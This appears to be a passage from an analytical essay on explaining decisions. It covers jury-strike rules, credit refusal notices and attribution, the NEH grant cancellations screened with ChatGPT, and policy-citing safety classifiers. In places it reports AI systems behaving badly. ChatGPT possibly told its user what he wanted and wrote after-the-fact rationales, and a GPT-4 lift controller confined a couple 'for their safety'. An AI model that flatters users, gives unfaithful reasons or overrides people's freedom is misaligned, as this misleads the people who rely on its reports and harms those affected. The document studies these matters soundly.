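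Marshall joined the *Batson* majority but warned that any prosecutor can easily produce a neutral reason and that judges are badly placed to second-guess it. In earlier cases prosecutors had said, for example, that a juror was "uncommunicative" or "never cracked a smile". He added that lawyers may deceive themselves. A prosecutor might sincerely find a Black juror "sullen" or "distant" when the same behaviour in a white juror would have made no impression, and a judge with the same bias might agree. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory strikes. Powell answered only that the Court had no reason to think prosecutors and judges would neglect their duty.

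Unconscious bias weakens the *Batson* procedure because the judge has to find *purposeful* discrimination. A judge who believes that the prosecutor was sincere can reject the objection even if race affected the choice. The comparator test can still show that a prosecutor was inconsistent if he kept divorced white jurors and struck divorced Black ones, whether or not he knows why he did it.

The test also works badly on reasons like "sullen", because a transcript shows who was divorced but rarely who else looked sullen. If bias affected how the prosecutor saw the juror, comparing only the people he called sullen would hide it. Similarly, in the heating case, the address changed the label "not ordinarily resident" before anyone applied rule 4.

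Jury selection is otherwise well suited to comparing cases, because one prosecutor chooses from one panel within a short period and the prospective jurors' answers are on the record. The woman refused under rule 4 would have to find other people who had been away for five months, and the county holds their files. Someone testing an AI system might be able to create a matching case instead of searching for one.

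### Rules that do not ask for the motive

In 2018, Washington State adopted General Rule 37, under which a judge must refuse a peremptory strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The judge no longer has to find purposeful discrimination. The rule defines the observer as someone who knows that unconscious and institutional biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have kept people off juries in the state. Judges can therefore refuse a strike even if they believe the prosecutor's stated reason is sincere.

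The rule also lists reasons that are *presumptively invalid* (the judge starts by assuming they are unacceptable) because lawyers have historically used them to exclude minority jurors. The list includes distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, having a child outside marriage and being close to someone with a criminal conviction. Three of the four Black jurors in *Pitchford* were excluded partly or wholly for reasons on this list. Lawyers who want to rely on a juror's demeanour, such as a lack of eye contact, must raise it promptly so that the judge or the other side can confirm it.

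Under the Washington rule, the comparator test is still one of the circumstances a judge should consider, along with the number of questions put to each juror. But an inconsistency no longer has to prove what the prosecutor was thinking.

In *State v. Jefferson* (2018), a prosecutor had struck the last Black member of the jury panel at a Black man's trial. The Washington Supreme Court held that the defendant had not proved purposeful discrimination under the old test. It then replaced that test with the objective-observer standard, applied the new standard to the same strike, and ordered a new trial.

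California's section 231.7, which has applied to criminal trials since 2022, resembles Washington's rule but sets a slightly higher standard for rejecting a strike. The judge must find a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would view race, or another protected characteristic such as gender or religion, as a factor in the strike. California's list of suspect reasons is also longer than Washington's. A lawyer can still rely on a listed reason by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it is unrelated to the juror's group and bears on whether the juror could be fair. Judges may consider only the reasons the lawyer gave, as in *Miller-El*.

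Prosecutors raise the serious objection that the lists can block a strike even if race had nothing to do with it. A person who distrusts the police may well be less willing to believe a police witness, and a lawyer who cites that distrust may be giving the real reason for the strike. The harm at trial is modest, because the prosecutor can still ask the judge to remove anyone who cannot be fair. It is greater on appeal, where a mistaken ruling on one juror can mean a new trial for someone whose guilt was not in doubt.

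Lawyers can also learn the lists and choose reasons that are not on them. The objective-observer standard is meant to catch such substitutes, but reasonable judges may disagree about what an imaginary observer could think. A better measure of the reforms than the number of successful objections would be whether strikes remove fewer qualified Black jurors. The new standards are easier to meet, so more objections would succeed even if prosecutors behaved exactly as before.

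Arizona avoided these difficulties by abolishing peremptory strikes from January 2022, the remedy Marshall had proposed in *Batson*.

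## Credit refusals: a legal duty to report what the scoring model used

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused. A lender that refuses someone because of a points score can look up where the applicant lost points, whereas a judge who doubts a prosecutor's reason for striking a juror has to infer the real reason from comparisons.

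The duty covers any *adverse action*, such as refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either give its reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which contains the Act's detailed rules, requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low.

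The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules, also publishes an official commentary on them. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose every principal reason, even one that seems odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

Judges have no comparable duty. Under Fallon's account of candour, a judge must sincerely believe the arguments in an opinion, but a lender that sincerely gives the wrong reason has still broken the rule. A lender's wrong reason is also easier to detect, because anyone with the lender's scorecard and the applicant's file can check the notice. By contrast, Spamann and Klöhn couldn't tell which of the judges they studied had given incomplete reasons.

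The commentary applies a similar standard to loan officers who decide by judgment. Their reasons must relate to the parts of the file they actually reviewed, but whether they do is about as hard to verify as a judge's account. If a lender uses both a scoring model and an officer's judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

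Some lenders also refuse credit automatically when a file contains a particular fact, such as a bankruptcy, and they must then disclose that fact. The equivalent in the heating case would be to disclose the label "not ordinarily resident", which would still hide the influence of the woman's address.

### Two correct answers from one scorecard

Suppose a lender gives points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 170. An applicant scores 140. The lender can choose the principal reasons for refusing her by comparing her points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who narrowly passed. The commentary allows both methods.

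| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 55 | 90 | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 60 | 25 | 45 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 45 | 20 | 42 | 17 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 30 | 5 | 27 | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 225 | 85 | 174 | 34 |

Compared with all applicants, her biggest shortfalls are in her repayment record and her debts. If she is compared only with applicants who barely passed, her biggest shortfalls are in her time in the job and her debts, and her repayment record drops to third. This is because, in this example, people who barely pass tend to have poor repayment records too, but have held their jobs for longer.

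A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send her either of two accurate notices, which leaves it some room to choose the method whose reasons are easier to defend. It could instead list all four factors, since the commentary advises only against giving more than four, but then she would not know which mattered most.

She can't tell from either ranking how to get the loan. She needs another 30 points. An average repayment record would add 35, enough for approval. An average time in the job would add only 20, even though the second method ranks that factor first.

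### When the factors interact

A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, so the lender can always compare them, but a learned model may not produce separate points. Suppose our applicant has high debts and a new job, and the model takes 40 points off anyone with both but nothing off anyone with only one.

If we reduce her debts and rerun the model, she gets all 40 points back. She also gets all 40 back if we leave her debts alone and give her a longer time in the job. By this test, each factor took away 40 points, which makes 80, although she lost only 40.

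*Attribution methods* try to divide a model's output among its inputs. A common one uses the Shapley value, from game theory. It starts with a comparison applicant, changes the factors one at a time to the real applicant's values, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. For $n$ factors, the share of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - f(S_{\pi,i})\right]$$

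Here $\pi$ is one of the possible orders and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of factors changed before $i$ in that order. The function $f$ gives the model's score when the factors in the set have the real applicant's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's.

Suppose the comparison applicant has low debts and a long-held job. Changing the debts first doesn't affect the score, and then changing the job lowers it by 40 points. If the job is changed first, the whole 40-point drop comes from changing the debts. Averaging over the two orders attributes 20 points to each factor.

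Now suppose the comparison applicant also has a new job. The debts then account for all 40 points, double the share the method assigned to them before. On the scorecard, choosing a comparison group with less time in the job would not have changed the gap for debts. The choice of method therefore matters more here, and the commentary gives less guidance on it. Both of its methods assume a separate score for each factor, and it allows other methods only if they give substantially similar results.

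A tester can confirm that lower debts would have restored the 40 points, but not that the debts were responsible for exactly 20 of them, because the model's calculation doesn't divide the points by cause. "With lower debts you would have scored 40 points more" is therefore a safer statement of a principal reason than any percentage share.

The lender may calculate all this days after the refusal, but that is less worrying than an agency giving its reasons late. If the lender has kept the model and the file unchanged, anyone with access to both can run the application again.

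### The withdrawn circulars

In its policy statement *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. It warned in a note that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible for some models.

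The circular also said that the notices help people correct mistakes in their files or improve their credit. It cited an appeals court's reasoning that knowing they must explain their decisions will discourage lenders from discriminating. Wald and Posner had similar hopes for judges who have to write opinions.

A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), says lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms if its items don't accurately identify why they refused someone. An appendix to Regulation B had already ruled out "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". Claimants might have suspected the Social Security Administration of doing much the same with its stock paragraphs. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023)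 explains that some models used data from consumer surveillance that had no obvious connection to repaying a loan. Lenders had to name such factors even if they would surprise the applicant.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 and lists them on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were 2 of 67 documents withdrawn in a single notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. The agency gave three reasons for withdrawing them all: it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody's reliance on the guidance was strong enough to justify keeping it. None of these reasons was that the circulars were wrong about algorithms. The agency also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

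The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons, however complicated their models are. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains that lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court (NCLC, 2025). But a borrower can no longer cite the circulars as the CFPB's current position.

In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a mortgage trade magazine, Liput (2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" with the same message. This account is doubtful because it closely matches Circular 2022-03, the first of the withdrawn pair, and Liput may have confused the two.

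### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives applicants a right to information about how a company used their personal data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and she argued that she had not received it.

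The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

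For our scorecard applicant, that could mean telling her that 30 more points for her repayment record would have got her the loan, provided the lender also explained what earns those points. This is more useful than either American notice. But many different changes might have got her the loan, and a lender that chooses which to mention has the same kind of freedom as one that chooses a comparison group.

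Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An independent body can therefore examine the model's workings even if the applicant never sees them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by certain high-risk AI systems. Most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Those affected can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's part in it. The right also applies when a human made the final decision based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

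The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the high-risk classification, so it is uncertain whether a refused borrower can rely on it before that date.

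### What an accurate notice leaves out

The American notice identifies the factors but doesn't explain them. Under the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently or why that should matter. A lender that uses a learned model may know only that, in its past data, people who had moved recently missed more payments.

The more serious omission is that the notice doesn't reveal whether a factor is a *proxy*, a neutral-looking substitute for something the lender isn't allowed to use. Suppose many applicants with a short length of residence are recent immigrants. Moving often may itself make people more likely to miss payments, or the model may be using length of residence largely as a substitute for national origin, which the Act forbids lenders to consider. The notice would be the same, and accurate, in both cases. PYMNTS's *Fed's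 AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions.

An applicant can't detect a proxy from a single notice. Detecting one requires comparing results across many applicants, as an audit of the whole system would. From 1977, Regulation B gave such comparisons legal force through the *effects test*, which allowed challenges to neutral practices that fell more heavily on a protected group, even without proof that the lender intended this. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says this part of the regulation had stayed largely unchanged for almost fifty years.

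The CFPB removed the test in April 2026. According to its *Regulations and policy* page, the agency believes the Act does not recognise liability for effects alone. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* sets out the agency's argument that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that those words don't refer to effects. The agency also worried that the test could push lenders into balancing applicants by race. Its new commentary prohibits a neutral factor only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a protected group.

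A model has no intentions, so a challenger must now prove what its developers or the lender intended. As in jury selection, an intent test misses bias that nobody intended. It also gives lenders a reason not to check what length of residence stands in for, because a lender that hasn't checked can more easily deny having used it as a proxy.

Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, which welcomes the new rule, notes that borrowers can still challenge the effects of mortgage decisions under the Fair Housing Act and that state laws are unchanged. The rule will matter most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. It took effect on 21 July 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on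 29 October.

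## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's reasons

The scholars, museums and universities that lost federal humanities grants in April 2025 received letters citing the agency's priorities and the president's agenda. They could not tell from the letters that a government employee had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether each of hundreds of projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion. By contrast, an American lender that refuses a loan has to tell the applicant which factors its model used.

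The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which Congress created in 1965 to support work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Between 1 and 3 April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual recipients sued in a federal court in New York. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* describes in detail how the government chose which grants to cancel.

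### How the government chose the grants

Normally, outside experts review an application for an NEH grant, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the agency's chair decides. The agency rarely cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who has twice been acting chairman, could recall only a couple of cancellations in about twenty years, and the ones he described involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

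In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated their connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable". In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or with humanities grants. Fox had already searched the project descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted projects into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

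Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He entered each project's short description into ChatGPT with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with "Yes." or "No." and include an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

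One project was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", and added "#DEI". Nothing in the explanation concerns diversity, equity or inclusion. The answer was also about 175 characters long, which exceeded the limit set in the prompt.

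Another project planned discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans. ChatGPT returned "Yes" because the project would "uplift and recognize" their contributions, in line with DEI principles. This explanation at least mentions something people associate with DEI. But ChatGPT returned "No" for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, because it "focuses on veterans".

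Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the NEH staff's ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald testified that he did not know Fox had used ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

Because the reasons were in writing, McDonald could still see that some of them were poor. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Although the decision was McDonald's by law, he did not have the power in practice to change the result.

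### The letter, the spreadsheet and the selection

The government's letters, its spreadsheets and the evidence about the selection give different grounds for cancelling the same grants.

| | Ground for cancelling | Who produced it | Who received it in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter | The grant no longer served the agency's priorities and broke the grant terms, and NEH was redirecting money to the president's agenda. | DOGE staff, who added McDonald's typed signature | The recipients |
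| "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheet | A short explanation of how the project related to DEI | ChatGPT, from Fox's question | McDonald and other officials |
| Selection that McMahon found | The Biden administration had awarded the grant, or DOGE associated the project with DEI or other ideas the administration disliked. | Fox and Cavanaugh, who built on the NEH staff's ratings | Nobody outside the government |

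The letter's claim about broken terms had no support, because DOGE had not examined whether any recipient had complied. The claim about priorities was probably true, but it was too broad for a recipient to learn from it what was wrong with the project. The version of the letter that McMahon quotes does not mention DEI, though the government later told her it did not dispute cancelling grants for their perceived relation to DEI.

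ChatGPT's reasons in the spreadsheet were more candid, but they may not have been why the grants were cancelled either. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had labelled as DEI and cancelled "on that basis and that basis alone". That leaves roughly 420 that it cancelled without the label. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be on the list to keep, so the 40 spared grants must also have been unlabelled. On these approximate figures, a grant without the label had less than a one-in-ten chance of being spared, so most of the 1,057 would have been cancelled even without it.

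McMahon compared the two veterans' projects much as a judge compares jurors, and they are good evidence that ethnicity affected the label. She wrote that DOGE did not mark the West Texas project for termination, but she did not say whether it kept its grant in the end. None of this changed the outcome of the case, because she also held that it was unlawful to cancel a grant for having come from the Biden administration.

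### From 27 documents to about 3,700

McMahon had already blocked the cancellations temporarily in 2025, mainly because they appeared to punish particular viewpoints. The challengers had not yet shown that they were likely to win their separate claim that DOGE had no authority to cancel grants. The court then knew little about DOGE's role and had no details of how Fox had used ChatGPT.

The government then produced 27 documents, all from NEH, as the administrative record. On 18 December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. The documents did not show how the grants were selected, who had applied the criteria or what information they had used. She ordered the government to add the missing material and allowed discovery.

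The government handed over about 3,700 more documents, including material on the keyword searches and ChatGPT. The challengers' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched in good faith the first time and that the court had been falsely assured that the record was complete. With the new evidence, the challengers won their claim about DOGE's authority.

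McMahon cited *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census ruling on contrived reasons, to explain why she could look beyond the 27 documents. She quoted its requirement of "genuine justifications for important decisions" and its statement that judicial review must not become an "empty ritual". She reasoned that, without the missing material, a court could not tell whether the stated reasons reflected the actual decision.

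McMahon wrote that the fuller record was required "just as in" the census case. But in that case Wilbur Ross had given his reason in writing, whereas NEH's first record did not explain the selection. That is closer to *Overton Park*, where the Secretary had made no findings. She therefore justified her order by the gaps in the record, rather than by first finding strong evidence of bad faith.

She also used the census ruling only to decide what evidence the court needed. She did not set the cancellations aside on the ground that the letters gave a contrived reason.

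### What the court decided

McMahon granted summary judgment, which lets a judge decide without a trial when nobody can genuinely dispute the important facts. She held that the cancellations were unlawful on these grounds:

- **First Amendment:** the government discriminated against a viewpoint by cancelling grants that it associated with DEI. It also discriminated on the basis of political association by cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them.
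- **Equal protection, under the Fifth Amendment:** the government used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria for cancelling grants.
- **Lack of authority:** Congress gave power over the grants to NEH's chair and none to DOGE. Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions, and McDonald's name on the letters did not make them his.

She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money immediately, and NEH could still administer its grants on lawful grounds.

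The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out Trump's orders and reduce spending. It argued that it did not have to subsidise every kind of speech, that McDonald had made the final decision, and that a dispute over grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States. The argument about subsidies has some force, since Congress can choose what to fund. But Congress had told NEH to support work on subjects including minority and tribal cultures, so DOGE was rejecting projects for reasons that Congress had given for funding them.

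The government also tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, saying that Fox had used them only to bring out context and inform the rationales. McMahon compared this to a comedian's old catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". Fox had chosen the tool and written the question, and neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had disagreed with an answer and left the grant in place. She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

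Fox's testimony made this easier to decide. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the American Civil War. ChatGPT had labelled it DEI because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with the label, explaining that the film was "focused on a singular race".

Even without that testimony, the challengers would not have had to prove a hidden motive, as a defendant must under *Batson*, because McMahon treated the keywords and rationales as explicit classifications by race and other protected characteristics. Courts require a compelling justification for explicit racial classifications, whatever the government's motive. This approach works when officials write down the forbidden criterion, but it would not detect a model's reliance on race if the rationale did not mention race.

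### What the ruling leaves open about AI

McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, including the claim that the cancellations were arbitrary. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether a trial court like hers could hear such claims about grants, and the challengers would have gained nothing more by winning them. She criticised the rationales severely but did not rule on whether a reason written by ChatGPT can satisfy an agency's duty to explain itself.

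She also did not rule that agencies can't use a chatbot to sort grants. The challengers would have won on the same grounds if Fox had written every rationale himself. None of her holdings would clearly have forbidden McDonald to use ChatGPT to find recipients who had failed to file required reports, check each answer and cancel those grants. If he had signed the list without checking it, a court would have to decide whether he had really considered the cases, which was the problem with the Nevada referees.

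The ruling comes from a single trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (June 2026) reports that NEH has begun restoring the grants. The entry does not mention an appeal, but the government may still have filed one. It also attributes the cancellations to McDonald, acting on information from subordinates. The signature on the letters implied the same, but McMahon rejected that account.

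### What the stored questions and answers could prove

Fox had to type his question to ChatGPT, whereas an official deciding alone would not have to write it down. He also kept the project descriptions and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet. Anyone with the file could see that he had left DEI undefined, that "at all" set a very low threshold, and that ChatGPT had only a short description to work from. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, calls this kind of "smoking gun" extremely rare in constitutional litigation.

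The record of the officials' own conversations is less complete, because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that automatically deleted some of their messages. Fox testified that the substantive work took place by email and on government phones. McMahon criticised the government for failing to preserve records but imposed no penalty. The challengers had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep them from the court.

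The spreadsheet shows what Fox asked ChatGPT and what answers he received, but not why ChatGPT gave them. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Nobody tested this explanation, and the "No" for the West Texas project shows that ChatGPT did not always give Fox a reason to cancel.

The explanations may also have been post hoc, even though each appeared in the same reply as its answer. Fox required "Yes" or "No" before the explanation, and a language model generates text in order. Unless his version of ChatGPT first worked through the question in hidden text, it wrote each explanation to follow an answer it had already given.

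A tester could learn more by resubmitting the saved descriptions with small changes. Changing only "Chinese American" to "West Texas" would give a cleaner comparison than two different projects. The tester would have to repeat each question, since ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question, and would need the version of the model that Fox used, which the opinion does not identify.

All of this depends on access to the spreadsheet, which the recipients did not have and the first 27 documents did not include. McMahon ordered the fuller record because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review the whole record, although she never decided the claims under that Act. If higher courts rule that trial courts cannot hear such claims about grants, future challengers may need another legal way to get the same kind of evidence.

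### Repealing rules with language models

Ascher, a lawyer at the organisation Governing for Impact, links the cancelled grants to a larger plan to use AI to help cut federal regulations, which Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy proposed in November 2024. He says that since January 2025, DOGE and other agencies have sought to use language models to undo large numbers of rules "with barely any human oversight". Ascher, a critic of these plans, reads the ruling as a warning that they "will not work".

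The ruling supports him only in part. It means an agency cannot disown a discriminatory reason because a model wrote it. But an agency head repealing the agency's own regulation would usually have the authority that DOGE lacked, and a typical safety or banking rule does not raise the same questions about free speech or equal protection. A lawsuit over the repeal would therefore depend mainly on whether the agency had adequately explained the repeal, a question McMahon did not decide.

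Under *Chenery*, a model's text could count as the agency's reason if the agency head adopted it when issuing the repeal. A court would examine it the way the Supreme Court examined the airbag decision. An explanation as poor as the one for the plastics project would fail, but a fuller one might pass even if no official had thought about it.

Ascher would allow agencies to use language models for tasks such as reviewing research, finding weaknesses in a proposal and drafting analysis, but only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. Checking was feasible for the NEH grants, because each rationale was only a sentence or two long and McDonald could identify bad ones without knowing ChatGPT had written them. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox used "pressure tactics" to speed up the cancellations. On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top".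 Cavanaugh later admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House.

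## Language models that cite a written policy

When Justin Fox asked ChatGPT whether humanities projects related to DEI, he didn't define the term. Some newer language models apply a written policy that the user supplies and can cite the clause behind each answer. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, mainly to help websites decide which posts and messages break their rules.

An ordinary safety classifier never receives the policy it enforces. Its developers train it on thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, and it learns whatever separates the examples labelled as violations from the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes the policy and the content together and returns its reasoning and a label. A website can therefore change its policy without retraining the model. OpenAI also makes the much stronger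 claim that developers can review the reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

### From a post to a clause

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a sample policy on spam. Clause SP2.a forbids "cold promotion", such as an unsolicited advertisement for a course. Clause SP0.g allows vague claims like "This tool changes lives."

Suppose a member of a shopkeepers' forum writes "This bookkeeping course changed my life" and adds a link. Learned judgment enters at each step between the post and the label:

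1. The model reads the facts. The member may be selling the course or may only have taken it, and the model has to guess from the wording. It also sees only what the website sends. If someone had asked for recommendations an hour earlier, the model won't know unless the website includes the whole thread.
2. The model interprets the open terms. The policy defines unsolicited promotion as promotion "without user request or relationship". If the earlier question was about tax software, the definition doesn't settle whether that counts as a request for a bookkeeping course.
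3. The model chooses the clause. The post resembles both SP0.g and SP2.a. For unclear cases, the sample policy lowers the severity by one level, but its levels run from SP0 straight to SP2. One level below SP2 could mean SP0, which would allow the post, or a level that doesn't exist.

The model then returns a label and, if the developer wants one, a clause number. In the county's heating system, a learned component labelled the woman's file and ordinary software applied rule 4. Here one learned model does both, so the rule layer is only text that the model interprets.

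Policy writers can narrow the choice by including borderline examples. In a sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers, "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is allowed, but the same question with "to try the challenge" added is not. OpenAI published a set of such policies in March 2026, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

A learned component can also affect the result before the model reads the policy. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run, OpenAI recommends using small, fast classifiers to choose which content it examines. If the classifiers miss a post, gpt-oss-safeguard never checks it against the policy.

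The model produces its reasoning separately from its formatted answer. The guide advises developers to have the model "decide, then justify briefly" in the answer, with clause numbers. In the sample answer, the verdict comes first and the rationale last, so the model explains a decision it has already written, much as ChatGPT did for the grants. The longer reasoning comes before the verdict and is better evidence of what led to it. A website that stores only the short rationale would lose that evidence.

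OpenAI developed this approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding labels that matched experts' judgments. OpenAI believes this training taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgment. That may be true, but the model would have received the same reward if it had reached the experts' label for a different reason.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says the company put no direct training pressure on the reasoning text. This avoids teaching the model to write what a grader likes. But the report warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the user's policy.

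In OpenAI's internal test, the larger version answered 46.3 per cent of the items fully correctly and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. An answer counted only if the model was right under several policies at once, so its accuracy on a single policy should be higher. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform the model. A website that wants reasons with its labels may therefore have to accept less accurate labels.

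### Policies and values learned in training

In *deliberative alignment*, a forerunner of this design from December 2024, OpenAI trains a model to recall a written safety specification and reason about how it applies before answering. The model learns the specification during training, so the text isn't supplied with each request. To check the reasoning, a reader has to find the specification elsewhere and see whether the model recalled it correctly. OpenAI reports that the method made its models safer on several measures, but this doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the safer answers.

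Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its written principles a *constitution*. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's original training method used them. A copy of the model criticised a response under a randomly chosen principle, and the model revised the response. Anthropic trained the model on the revisions, then had a model compare pairs of responses under a principle and used those preferences for further training. The principles shaped the finished model, but it could answer without consulting them, so a citation to a principle would not show that the model had looked it up.

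Anthropic's 2026 constitution relies more on explained values than on rules. A value is harder to check than a clause number because people can honestly disagree about whether an answer was considerate. But the explanations give readers a purpose to judge the answer against. He et al. had complained that earlier constitutions lacked anything like the legislative history that helps courts interpret a statute, and these explanations provide some of that.

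### One rule, opposite results

He and colleagues describe an exchange in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A deadly virus had locked down the city, and when a couple wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. After a further prompt indicated that time had passed, it released them because holding them longer might do more harm than good. GPT-4 could have cited the first law to justify both keeping the couple inside and releasing them.

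They then ran a larger test with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's earlier principles for Claude. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent.

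One dissenting verdict was enough to count as disagreement, and some rules fit the conversations poorly. For example, it is hard to judge whether advice about a spreadsheet shows a desire to benefit humanity. But He and colleagues also had each model judge the same conversation under the same rule with two different instructions, one to interpret the rule narrowly, by its wording, and the other to interpret it broadly, by its purpose. They then examined the cases where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts.

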